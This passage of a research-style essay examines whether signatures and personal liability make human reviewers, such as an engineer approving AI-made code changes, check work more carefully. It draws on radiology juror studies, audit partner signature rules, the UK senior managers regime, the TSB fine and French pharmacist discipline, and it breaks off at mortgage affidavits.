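The threat is plausible. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images, and more than 52% of respondents in a survey of breast imaging specialists found the fear of a lawsuit stressful.

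In software, a pull request usually keeps the AI reviewer's comments next to the human approval. If having a clean AI verdict on file cut Owen's chance of being penalized for a missed defect from 10% to 2%, the review-effort model predicts that he would halve his reading time. Deleting the comments would prevent him from using the verdict as an excuse, but would also destroy evidence that an investigator might need.

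### How mock jurors assign blame

The radiologists' fear seems to be justified, at least in experiments where members of the public act as jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. They considered a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had found it.

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a different workflow would protect the radiologist. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a patient who suffered brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that an AI had flagged. The radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI's warning, in one version, and both before and after the warning in the other.

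Nearly 75% of the jurors thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice. The patient was no better off in the second version, since the radiologist missed the same bleed both times. Jurors apparently gave credit for the effort, or for forming an opinion without the machine's help.

This could be useful to an employer, because a first reading without the AI also keeps the AI's mistakes from influencing the reader. But it takes more time, and a reader can easily look for three seconds and record that as a first reading. It is also unknown whether reading twice would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). That case is more worrying for Owen, because when the AI finds nothing wrong, he has a reason to approve without looking.

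Earlier work by the team found that jurors were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. A company that measured its AI reviewer's false alarms could therefore give some protection to engineers who overrule it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that without such figures radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI "because the cost of disagreeing with it is too high".

Other researchers have studied treatment decisions, where there is an established standard of care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, showed 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany.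 The patient in their case had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one. The 1,202 Americans rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

| | Doctor followed the AI | Doctor rejected the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Patient received a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI added 0.42 points whichever dose the patient received, while giving the standard dose added 0.29. A doctor who gave a nonstandard dose on the AI's advice therefore looked about as reasonable as one who gave the standard dose against its advice.

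Judges in Germany usually rely on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers also asked 248 German doctors. Despite their expertise, they too judged a colleague more harshly for rejecting an AI's recommendation of the standard dose than for accepting it, with average ratings of 5.31 and 6.03 respectively.

These differences are modest, and reading a few paragraphs about an imaginary patient is different from hearing a trial. But if signatories expect courts to think this way, a larger penalty could lead them to follow the AI's opinion instead of the evidence. They would stop more releases when the AI gives a warning, which is useful when the warning is right. But they would add least on the defects that the AI has missed, where a company most needs a second opinion.

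### When almost every change is fine

People searching for something tend to miss a larger share of it when it is rare, probably because they get used to finding nothing and give up sooner. Bernstein and colleagues did not tell their radiologists how many of the patients had cancer, because knowing this could have affected how they read the X-rays.

Most of these experiments included far more errors than a signatory would normally see. The AI was wrong about 13% of Bernstein's X-rays and nearly all of Marcoccia's film questions, whereas Owen finds a serious defect in about one change in 100. Researchers have a practical reason for this. If only 1% of Bernstein's 90 X-rays had shown cancer, there would probably have been just one case, too few to measure how often people miss cancers.

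A penalty may therefore work less well on rare defects than it did on film questions. Marcoccia's participants met a wrong answer almost every time they consulted the AI, so they didn't have to stay alert through hundreds of correct ones. A penalty can change Owen's intentions more easily than his concentration, so he may intend to read carefully and still skim the 150th clean change of the day.

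A penalty may also make Owen reject more changes without making him better at telling defective ones from sound ones. Suppose 10 changes in 1,000 contain a serious defect. At first Owen rejects only those that look clearly wrong, and stops six defective changes and 20 sound ones. After the penalty rises, he rejects anything unusual, and stops eight defective changes and 200 sound ones. He catches more defects, but the share of his rejections that are justified falls from 23% to 4%, and his colleagues will soon stop taking his rejections seriously. An experiment that counted only the defects he caught would make the penalty look like a success.

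### Careers, routine and signatures

None of these experiments put anyone's career at risk. A ten-cent penalty is tiny compared with losing a professional licence, so the experiments may understate both how much effort a serious threat would produce and how strongly it would push people to agree with the machine. Bernstein and colleagues consider the lack of real legal or financial consequences the most important limitation of their study.

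Months of routine could also change people's behaviour. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports interviews with British radiologists before and after the health service introduced a program to prioritise chest X-rays. Beforehand, liability was their main legal and ethical concern. Those who had been wary of disagreeing with the program soon became comfortable overruling it once they had used it. The deference that Bernstein and colleagues observed may therefore fade with practice. But interviews can't show whether the radiologists were overruling the program in the right cases.

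*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from six years at a German bank. Loan officers there had to justify an AI system's decisions to customers but could not overrule them. Many didn't understand the system's explanations and were afraid to admit it. Because they were accountable for decisions they couldn't change, they focused on sounding convincing and gave customers familiar reasons, such as a weak credit history, even when these had nothing to do with the decision.

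Few participants in any of these experiments were experts whose jobs include signing off on work. The pilots, radiologists and managers came closest, and their results give little support to the idea that simply telling professionals they are accountable makes them check machines better.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of a signature. Wiles and colleagues asked all their managers to sign off the documents, so there was no comparison group that didn't sign. A company could test this by asking a random half of its engineers to sign each approval they give, and comparing how many planted defects each half caught. It would have to keep everything else the same, including the number of changes each engineer reviewed, because if the engineers who signed also had more time to read, the extra time might explain the difference.

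## Before-and-after studies of compulsory signatures

Company audits come close to a natural experiment on signatures. An audit firm checks a company's annual accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. The engagement partner, a senior accountant at the firm, leads the work. In Britain, the Netherlands and the United States, the partner used to sign only the firm's name. When regulators began to require the partner's own name, the partner's job and firm stayed the same, and the firm was already liable for a negligent audit. Researchers could then compare accounts from before and after the change.

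The new rules mostly made partners more visible rather than more liable. Under the UK's Companies Act 2006, a partner takes on no extra civil liability merely because the audit report identifies them. American partners already faced lawsuits and regulatory penalties. The studies therefore test the effect of naming a signatory who already has something to lose, as a QP does.

### How researchers measure an audit

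Outsiders can't see how carefully a partner read the file, so researchers look for signs of that care in the accounts. Their most common measure is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the gap between a company's profit and the cash its business brought in. If a furniture maker with £100 million of assets reports a profit of £9 million but takes in only £3 million of cash, its accruals are £6 million, or 6% of its assets. Some of this may be money customers will pay next month. But accruals also depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, which makes them a convenient way to inflate profits.

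Researchers estimate normal accruals from other companies in the same industry and year. Min Liu (2020), in *Real and accrual-based earnings management*, uses this version, where A is the company's assets at the start of the year:

accruals / A = a + b × (1 / A) + c × (change in sales / A) + d × (property and equipment / A) + abnormal accruals

If the formula predicts accruals of 4% for the furniture maker, the other 2% is abnormal. A strict auditor should make managers correct doubtful estimates, so researchers treat a fall in abnormal accruals as a sign of better auditing. They can be wrong about a single company, whose abnormal accruals may come from a large order delivered just before the end of the year.

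Restatements, in which a company corrects published accounts, are clearer evidence that an auditor missed something, but they take time to appear. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) calculated an average of 786 days from the start of the misstated period to the announcement. Researchers also count qualified opinions, in which the auditor expresses reservations about the accounts. A rise in these could mean that partners are finding more problems or are more nervous. Higher audit fees are just as ambiguous, since a firm may be charging for extra work or extra risk.

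Most of the studies then compare two groups of companies:

estimated effect = change under the new rule − change in the comparison group

If abnormal accruals fall from 6% to 4% of assets under the new rule and from 6% to 5% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of one percentage point. This estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

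### The British and Dutch signature rules

British audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found that in the first year abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies just met an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, and audit fees rose. Comparisons of British companies with American and other European ones gave generally similar results. In one comparison, with 2,104 observations, abnormal accruals fell by an estimated 4.1% of assets, or about £4.1 million for a company with £100 million of assets.

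These are the most encouraging results in the literature, but the rule came into force during the financial crisis and at around the same time as other parts of the Companies Act. Bédard, Brousseau and Sirois (2024), in *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality*, warn that comparisons with foreign companies may not remove the effects of either.

Min Liu studied the British companies most likely to be manipulating their profits, those that had only just made a profit, beaten the previous year's or met analysts' forecasts. After the signature rule, these companies showed no significant change in abnormal accruals or in "real" earnings management, in which managers change the business itself to improve the figures, for example by cutting research. Using a simpler analysis, Liu reproduced the fall in abnormal accruals that Carcello and Li had found across companies generally.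 So the average may have improved without much change at the companies where a more careful partner should have made the most difference.

*The facade of accountability* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Carcello and Li. It compares British companies with those in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier. After the British rule took effect, both abnormal accruals and real earnings management rose notably in the UK. The paper describes the signature as mainly ceremonial, especially in industries with little risk of lawsuits, where partners worry about keeping clients and fees. The rise in accruals doesn't prove that companies used the signature as cover for managing earnings, however, and the choice of comparison countries may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies.

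In another British study, *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, S. Liu (2017) found that analysts had better information after the rule, partly because audits had improved. This supports Carcello and Li, though it is indirect evidence about what partners did.

The Netherlands had no tradition of personal signatures before it introduced them under EU law. *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared several measures of Dutch audit quality before and after the change, and with British figures. It detected no substantial improvement.

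### A name on a separate form in the United States

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, suggested in 2009 that partners should sign their audit reports. It thought signing would make partners feel more accountable, and investors would benefit from knowing which partner was responsible. Investor groups agreed. The large audit firms replied that partners already cared about their reputations, and that greater legal risk would lead them to do unnecessary work.

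After six years of argument, the PCAOB compromised. Partners would still sign the firm's name on the report, but the firm would identify them in a separate document, Form AP, which the PCAOB publishes on its website. The rule took effect on 31 January 2017, and firms have 35 days to file the form. Firms found the form much less worrying because naming partners in the report itself could have exposed the partners to additional claims under securities law.

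Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality improved significantly in the first year of Form AP. Fees also rose, and auditors finished sooner. An earlier version of the paper compared these audits with the previous year's but had no comparison group of companies unaffected by the rule, so the effects of other changes in 2017 could be mistaken for effects of the form.

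Cunningham and colleagues first made the same kind of comparison, using 2,203 to 3,226 companies depending on the measure. They too found lower abnormal accruals and higher fees, though auditors seemed to make more mistakes in their opinions on companies' internal controls. They then added comparison groups to test whether Form AP had caused these changes.

The cleverest of these groups was companies that had already revealed their audit partner. Some companies introduce the partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and put a recording or transcript online. The researchers searched the websites of 1,500 large and medium-sized companies and found 167 that had identified the partner in this way in 2016. If being publicly identifiable makes partners more careful, Form AP should have had less effect on these companies than on the others. The second group had audit reports dated just before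 the rule began, and the third was made up of British companies.

Most of the apparent improvement disappeared, with eight of the nine measures of audit quality showing no significant effect. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their profits sooner. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the companies that had already revealed their partners, but did not differ significantly from those of the other two groups.

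A lack of statistical significance doesn't prove that Form AP had no effect. For abnormal accruals, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. That range includes a modest improvement, but not one as large as the 4.1% that Carcello and Li estimated in Britain.

There was some sign of lower abnormal accruals at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits. That would make sense, because weak controls leave more problems for a partner to find, and a high risk of lawsuits gives the partner more reason to worry about missing them. But the researchers tested 11 characteristics of clients and auditors against several measures, so a few significant results could easily be due to chance.

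### Three ways to identify a partner in Canada

Canada introduced different rules for identifying audit partners at different companies over ten years, so Bédard and colleagues could compare Canadian companies. From December 2008, auditors in Quebec had to put the partner's permit number on the report. Later, Form AP covered Canadian companies that were also listed in the United States. Finally, auditors of the remaining listed companies had to put the partner's name in the report.

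The researchers used eight measures of audit quality, including restatements, in four tests. Three tests looked at the short-term effect of each rule, and the fourth followed the permit numbers over a longer period. Only three of the 32 results were significant, all improvements. If the rules had no effect, chance alone would produce about 1.6 significant results at the usual 5% threshold, or 3.2 at 10%, though it would not favour improvements over declines.

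I find this more convincing than the British results, because the companies shared an economy and nearly all the same regulations.

| Study | Rule | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | UK signature | US and European companies | Better on several measures; higher fees |
| Min Liu | UK signature | Earlier years and other EU companies | No significant change at suspect companies |
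| *The facade of accountability* | UK signature | Four European markets | More earnings management |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch signature | Earlier years and UK companies | No substantial change |
| Burke and colleagues | US Form AP | The previous year | Better quality; higher fees; less delay |
| Cunningham and colleagues | US Form AP | Companies with known partners, earlier reports and UK companies | No significant change on eight of nine measures |
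| Bédard and colleagues | Three Canadian rules | Other Canadian companies | Three significant improvements in 32 results |

### Why a name may have changed so little

American partners may already have been about as careful as accountability could make them, because the PCAOB inspected their audits and could punish them personally, and their own firms reviewed their work. That would help explain why Carcello and Li found a larger effect in Britain, where auditors faced less risk of a lawsuit. But Canadian partners showed little improvement, even though regulation in Canada was also less strict than in the United States.

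Partners may also care less about a form on a regulator's website than about signing the report. Investor groups made this argument before Form AP began, and Cunningham and colleagues thought it might explain their results. The Canadian study weakens this explanation too, since naming the partner in the report made no widespread difference either.

Publishing the audit partner's name matters only if people use it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which investors were less willing to invest in a company if its audit partner had another client that had restated its accounts. But another early study found no significant share trading around the publication of the forms. If investors and audit committees rarely look up the partner, the name adds little to the expected penalty. In the notation of the four links, the sanction S stays the same and p barely rises, so the partner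 has little reason to change their effort.

Naming one person can also make colleagues less careful. *What's in a Name? Reputation and Monitoring in the Audit Market*, a theoretical paper, considers an audit firm in which a second partner monitors the first. When investors know only the firm's name, a bad audit hurts both partners' reputations. Once they know who led the audit, the second partner has less to lose and so less reason to monitor. The named partner may work harder while the firm's internal checks get weaker, so the overall effect is uncertain. The paper suggests higher fees, stronger incentives inside the firm or outside monitoring as solutions. If a software company made Owen the only person answerable for a change, the change's author might likewise test it less carefully.

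The audit studies give little reason to expect a signature alone to have much effect. They provide less evidence about personal liability, because none of these rules greatly increased what a careless partner could lose.

### Chief executives who certify the accounts

The United States tried a much harsher penalty for company executives. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statements, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the Act's requirements can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the offence is wilful.

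When the PCAOB proposed partner signatures in 2009, it cited these certifications as an example of how signing could make people feel more accountable. But their effect is difficult to isolate. The same Act created the PCAOB, made companies report on their internal controls and restricted the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients. Any of these changes could have improved companies' accounts. The requirement also applied to listed companies in general, so researchers can't easily find similar companies without it.

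The prison sentences also depend on what the executive knew. This gives chief executives a strong reason not to sign accounts they know are false, but much less reason to look for errors nobody has mentioned. Under the same rule, an engineer could be punished for approving a change with a bug they knew about, but not for approving a change without reading it.

A chief executive can't check every ledger, so many companies use sub-certification, in which managers give signed statements to the people above them. The Act doesn't require this. Suppose Grace runs a company with 40 divisions. Each division's head certifies its figures to her after collecting certificates from five managers. Grace's signature then relies on 240 others each quarter, or 960 a year.

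The certificates could help Grace find problems. A manager who knows that a customer will never pay has to mention it or sign a false statement, and she might otherwise never hear about the debt. But each division head may treat the five certificates as a reason not to look at the figures, and Grace may do the same with the 40 she receives. The folder would also help her show that she had no reason to suspect anything.

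Grace could count the certificates on which a manager reported a problem or refused to sign. If there were none among the 960, either her company's accounts would be extraordinarily good or many of the certificates would be nominal. She could then check the figures behind 20 certificates chosen at random.

### What bankers say about the UK regime

Under the UK's senior managers regime, a named person can be fined or banned for failing to take reasonable steps, so the regime should be a better test of personal liability than requiring a partner to sign an audit. However, most of the evidence on the regime comes from asking people what they think of it.

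The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew on a survey of 140 firms, interviews with practitioners and PRA supervisors, and regulatory data. Among respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had brought about positive and meaningful changes in behaviour. About 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account.

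Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the roughly 120 firms in the results were less than 10% of the 1,500 the regime covered. A well-chosen sample of that size could still represent the rest fairly well. I think the bigger problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator, which can inspect them and approve or reject their managers. The PRA itself advised caution for this reason.

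Employees of banks and building societies were less positive in a separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body. In 2019, 66% agreed that senior leaders in their organisation took responsibility, especially if things went wrong, up from 58% in 2016. This evidence is somewhat better because the employees were judging their bosses rather than themselves. But the survey covered a growing range of employees and had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the rise was due to the regime.

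The PRA's records suggest that formal consequences were rare. Firms must notify the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking its conduct rules. In about four and a half years, it received 16 notifications about senior managers. There were about 7,850 senior management posts, so this is roughly one notification a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA called the number modest and planned to remind firms of their duty to report. Since January 2016 it had also opened investigations into 26 individuals, but most of its completed cases concerned breaches of older rules.

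Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut the bonus of someone responsible. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent, because separate rules on bankers' pay already existed.

Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reports that some interviewees saw people make decisions more conscientiously and keep clearer records of how they made them. Others complained that managers had become defensive, avoided risks and called in lawyers to protect themselves. Both groups could be describing the same behaviour, because a manager who asks for a written explanation of a loan model may be testing it or preparing a defence, and the minutes would look much the same in either case.

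UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 banks. According to Mondaq, UK Finance concluded that banks had become more cautious about taking risks, but it found less evidence of a change among other staff. This matters for technical review because people well below the senior managers usually do it.

Australia introduced a similar regime for bank executives. Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations, and concluded that executives felt more accountable and worked more diligently. They also spoke to the executives' subordinates, who could say whether anything had changed, but the study still relies on people's accounts of behaviour rather than measurements of errors or losses.

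When the UK regime began in March 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that the regime was deterring some bankers from senior jobs and prompting others to play down their importance. By 2020, most firms had told the PRA that they could still recruit the people they needed. Some had trouble hiring from outside finance, particularly in information technology, though those specialists were in short supply anyway.

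*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) examines earlier British rules that changed how banks paid their executives. It compares UK banks with other British companies before and after 2010. Both groups came to contribute more to risk in the financial system as a whole, but the increase was smaller for banks. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out. The pay rules may therefore have reduced risk while driving away some capable people. However, they could affect every executive's bonus every year, whereas few senior managers will ever face a fine under the accountability regime.

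*When the music stops*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, argues that individual accountability works best alongside several other tools, and works only if the authorities are willing to act. If so, the effect of naming a manager might be hard to isolate, even in a good statistical study.

### A dozen audits a year or 200 changes a day

Suppose an audit partner signs 12 reports a year, each after months of work by a team. Owen has 2.4 minutes for each AI-made change, so he gives 12 approvals in 29 minutes. If the partner is nervous about signing, she can ask for more evidence, consult a colleague and try to charge the client for the extra time. On a 1,000-hour audit, a 4% rise in fees at the same hourly rate would pay for another 40 hours. Owen has no client to bill, so he can spend longer on one change only by neglecting another or letting the queue grow.

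Auditors also seem to do worse work when overloaded. Whitehouse (2016) describes research from the University of Alabama and Louisiana State University which found that companies whose auditors had high workloads had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to restate their accounts. These auditors were also less likely to warn that a company might fail, even when it showed signs of distress. Busy auditors may have had more difficult clients, so workload may not explain the whole difference. But the results fit the economic model's prediction that a penalty does little to improve an overloaded reviewer's work.

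Audit partners, like the pilots in the cockpit experiment, already had a lot at stake before they had to sign, so the weak results for them don't rule out a larger effect on an engineer who has enough time to read the change.

The volume of software changes also lets an employer measure reviewers much sooner. If 5% of the partner's 12 audits contain a serious error, she will miss at most about one every 20 months, and investors may not hear about it for years. Owen sees about two serious defects a day. After five months he will have seen about 200, enough to tell fairly reliably whether a reviewer catches 11% or 21% of them. This assumes that most defects are eventually found and that the reviewers receive similar changes. Some security flaws stay hidden for years, so the employer would also need to plant known bugs.

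With such a record, naming a reviewer could have consequences that Form AP rarely seems to have had. Owen's manager could act on a low score within months by training him or giving him less to review. But if she published the scores without adjusting for difficulty, reviewers would try to avoid the most complicated changes, which most need careful review.

Regulators can also use a name to establish who must fix a problem. In the UK, after meetings with a bank, the PRA increasingly asks which senior manager is responsible for fixing each important risk. A regulator could ask the same about a backlog of unreviewed code, and in Owen's company the answer would probably be his manager, Judith.

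## Case records of named signatories and mass signing

A signatory has more reason to fear a penalty if authorities have already punished someone in a similar job for a similar mistake. The closest case for software is in British banking, where the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer in 2023 over the launch of a new computer system. Punishments of QPs are harder to find. At American mortgage companies and one health insurer, employees signed thousands of documents a month with little or no reading.

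### The TSB migration

When TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014, it kept using Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB the following year and expected to save money by moving TSB to Sabadell's own system. TSB hired Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, to design, build, test and run a British version of that system. SABIS relied on 85 outside suppliers that had no direct contracts with TSB.

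Carlos Abarca became TSB's chief information officer in October 2015. He had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so he was now supervising a business he used to run. As a senior manager he was responsible for the bank's IT and its relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what he did, but it is the regulator's own version, and no tribunal tested it because Abarca settled.

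TSB first planned to switch systems in November 2017. By September the work was so late that the bank postponed the launch, and Abarca was instrumental in that decision. The new plan soon fell behind too. In January 2018, the bank's risk staff warned that an April launch would leave little room for a separate round of regression tests, which check that changes haven't broken existing features.

TSB also had some early evidence about SABIS from the few services it had moved ahead of the rest, including the mobile app and the cash machines. It had trouble with each of them. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that some of the incidents came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. The bank did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the remaining services.

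### One letter and one paragraph

In April 2018, TSB asked SABIS for assurance that the new system would perform as agreed. On 4 April, SABIS asked the four suppliers it considered critical to confirm their readiness. Three had confirmed by 5 April, when SABIS wrote to Abarca that it felt comfortable about the few remaining tests. The fourth replied on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give Lloyds final notice, which would end TSB's fallback option.

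Most of these supplier confirmations came with a list of unfinished tasks or tests. The PRA described them as partly statements of good intention or expectation.

On 17 April, Abarca signed an attestation for the board. Every executive had to provide one, and his differed from the others only in an extra paragraph about SABIS. In it he wrote that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He did not attach SABIS's letter of confirmation. TSB kept a copy in an online data room but left it out of the board papers, which included a 972-page memo recommending the launch.

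TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking and branch technology failed, mainly because of faults in configuration, capacity and coding. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December. According to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*, the bank paid £32.7 million in redress.

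### What reasonable steps would have been

The PRA found that Abarca had broken a conduct rule under which senior managers must take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business complies with regulation. Its criticisms were fairly specific:

- He did not have TSB formally reassess SABIS after the early services ran into trouble.
- He did not establish how much of the preparation SABIS and its critical suppliers had actually completed.
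- He did not verify whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' assurances before passing them on.
- He did not ask for an updated letter before signing his attestation.

None of this would have required him to read code. The outstanding tests finished on 17 April, the day he signed, so a short new letter with the results might have reached the board before it considered the launch on the 18th. The suppliers' contracts conformed to the PRA's rules, but he could not rely on them, because the regulator expected the bank's actual supervision to meet the same standard.

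This is close to the QP's standard for relying on other people's work. An engineer who relies on an AI reviewer is in a similar position to Abarca with his letter, though the AI's verdict at least describes a check that has already happened.

Better questions might not have prevented the failure. The PRA found that Abarca's failings contributed to the disruption, which is a weaker claim than saying he could have prevented it. SABIS might have answered every question truthfully and still reported that the tests had passed, since earlier tests had passed defective software.

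A thick compliance file does not always protect a careless manager. TSB had a grid of assurance questions with evidence filed under each, a risk department, internal auditors, and consultants who wrote more than 40 reports. The PRA was not impressed by the amount of paperwork and still asked what Abarca's one paragraph was based on.

However, the paragraph also made it easy for investigators to compare Abarca's sentence with the letter and see that the letter didn't support it. A cautious executive might conclude that it is safer to sign only the standard wording. That wouldn't have saved Abarca, who was responsible for SABIS whatever he wrote, but it would have given the PRA less evidence.

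### About 38 days' pay

The PRA based the fine on Abarca's income of £777,357 in the tax year before the launch. It took 15% for the seriousness of the breach, which came to £116,600, and then deducted 30% because he settled early. He paid £81,620, or about 38 days' gross pay, almost exactly five years after the migration.

According to a Bank of England news release, the PRA and FCA had fined TSB £48.65 million four months earlier. TSB's fine was nearly 600 times as large as his.

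The PRA did not find that Abarca had been dishonest or reckless, or had broken the rules on purpose. British regulators are therefore willing to punish an honest manager for relying too much on someone else's assurance, at least after a very public failure. The PRA also decided it did not need to increase the fine to deter others.

That seems optimistic if a manager fears only the fine. Suppose Owen earns £100,000 and faces a fine of the same proportion, £10,500. Under the earlier assumptions about defects and enforcement, the first minute he spends reading a change would cut his expected penalty by about 51p but cost him £1, so he would do best not to read it.

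For most senior managers, though, the bigger threat is probably a public document that names them and that any future employer can find. Nobody knows how much this harm amounts to in money, but it could easily exceed 38 days' pay. Other managers can also infer little from a single case about how likely they are to be next.

### Qualified Persons in the disciplinary records

France has the clearest published case of sanctions against someone in the QP's position. A "responsible pharmacist" there fills the QP's role and oversees a drug company's manufacturing and distribution. The national order of pharmacists publishes its disciplinary decisions with the names removed.

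The Ordre national des pharmaciens' *Décision n°2301-D* (2016) barred a responsible pharmacist from practising for three years, one year of which was suspended. His laboratory had made more than eight million capsules of a malaria drug and exported them to Africa without the necessary authorisations. The World Health Organization had alerted the French medicines regulator, ANSM, whose inspectors found that he had no adequate quality system and did not test his raw materials. A criminal court had already given him a 12-month suspended prison sentence and a €10,000 fine. He told the Ordre that African governments had pressed him to make the drug because of a health emergency.

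The charge that failed concerned the contents of the medicine, which matter most to a patient. ANSM had tested samples and concluded that the capsules contained too little of one active ingredient. The Ordre national des pharmaciens' *Décision n°2032-D* (2015), which records the first hearing, gives the shortfall in the children's version as 21%. The pharmacist disputed the tests, citing results from a university laboratory, and both disciplinary panels gave him the benefit of the doubt. The charges that succeeded concerned missing permits and poor systems, which investigators could prove from documents and an inspection.

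The ban may not have hurt him much either, since losing professional standing matters less to someone who is ready to leave the profession. By the time of the appeal, he had asked the order to remove him from its register and said he was continuing his work on medicinal plants.

The Ordre national des pharmaciens also took up the case of a responsible pharmacist at a firm that relabelled 20,120 boxes of Vepeside, a cancer drug. All the boxes came from batches that had expired by January 2002. The new labels covered the old batch numbers and gave an expiry date of December 2005.

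In another French case, involving expired vials of the cancer drug thiotepa, a court sentenced the two former directors of the distributor, Genopharm. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reports that they received suspended prison terms of six and 12 months after the firm distributed 96,829 substandard vials. In August 2011, the regulator had sent a formal notice about the site to the interim responsible pharmacist, according to ANSM's decision on the company.

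The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has publicised convictions of companies. It announced that two related firms were fined after a hospital patient received insulin syringes that contained no insulin and died. The MHRA's *Pharmaceutical company fined for manufacturing defective medicine* reports that the manufacturer Syri had to pay £51,000 plus costs over a medicine prescribed to a child who suffered seizures. British firms can make some medicines to order without a QP's certificate, so these may not have been failures by a QP.

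The MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data* describes a 2024 case in which Kamlesh Vaghjiani, a director and former quality assurance manager of Kappin Ltd, received a suspended prison sentence. He was guilty of deceiving the agency by giving it false data on how long a thyroid medicine stayed stable. People could easily mistake this for a case of mass signing, but a Qualified Person who signs without reading has not deliberately deceived anyone.

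The public record contains one well-documented punishment in France and a few related cases. None involves a QP who honestly but carelessly certified a bad batch, and no British, Irish or German case of that kind is well known. Several could still exist, because authorities do not always publish the action they take against individuals.

### Deterrence or weak enforcement

The list may be short because QPs fear for their careers and so rarely certify a batch they shouldn't. It may instead be short because authorities seldom punish QPs who certify carelessly.

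Both explanations predict few cases, so the number of cases can't show which is right. The files of batches that later proved defective would help. Suppose investigators reviewed 100 recalls and found five in which the QP had received a clear warning and certified the batch anyway. If nobody was punished in those five cases, enforcement would be weak. If none of the 100 files contained a warning, there would have been nobody to punish, but the QPs also could not have stopped those batches by reading the files more carefully.

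The cases that become public are mostly flagrant, which suggests weak enforcement more than effective deterrence. Deterrence should work best against deliberate offences such as relabelling expired drugs, because the offender has time to think about the consequences. Carelessness is also surely more common than fraud in most jobs, so if deterrence were the main explanation, the remaining cases should be mostly honest lapses. Authorities probably reserve formal penalties for conduct that is easy to prove and hard to excuse.

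The MHRA's *Actions as a result of referral to the Inspection Action Group ("IAG")* (2025) lists removing named individuals from a licence among the possible outcomes of a bad inspection. The group that advises on these cases meets about twice a month, according to the MHRA's page *Inspection Action Groups*. The page links to a public list of companies whose licences the agency has suspended or revoked, but mentions no such list for individuals. A QP could therefore lose a post without attracting much notice, which would limit how far the penalty deters other QPs.

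*Is Senior Management really responsible for GMP?*, a trade article, says that EU authorities used to focus more on QPs when quality failed, even though many QPs are only middle managers. It describes a Danish case in which inspectors found that a repackaging firm had falsified expiry dates and hidden information. The Danish Medicines Agency partly suspended the firm's authorisation and wanted it to replace its chief executive. If QPs at such firms have little power over their bosses, replacing the chief executive may protect patients better than removing another QP.

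### Ten thousand documents a month

In about half the American states, a lender usually has to go to court to repossess a home. It supports its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge what the borrower owes. Lying in an affidavit is a crime. After the housing crash, mortgage companies needed enormous numbers of affidavits.

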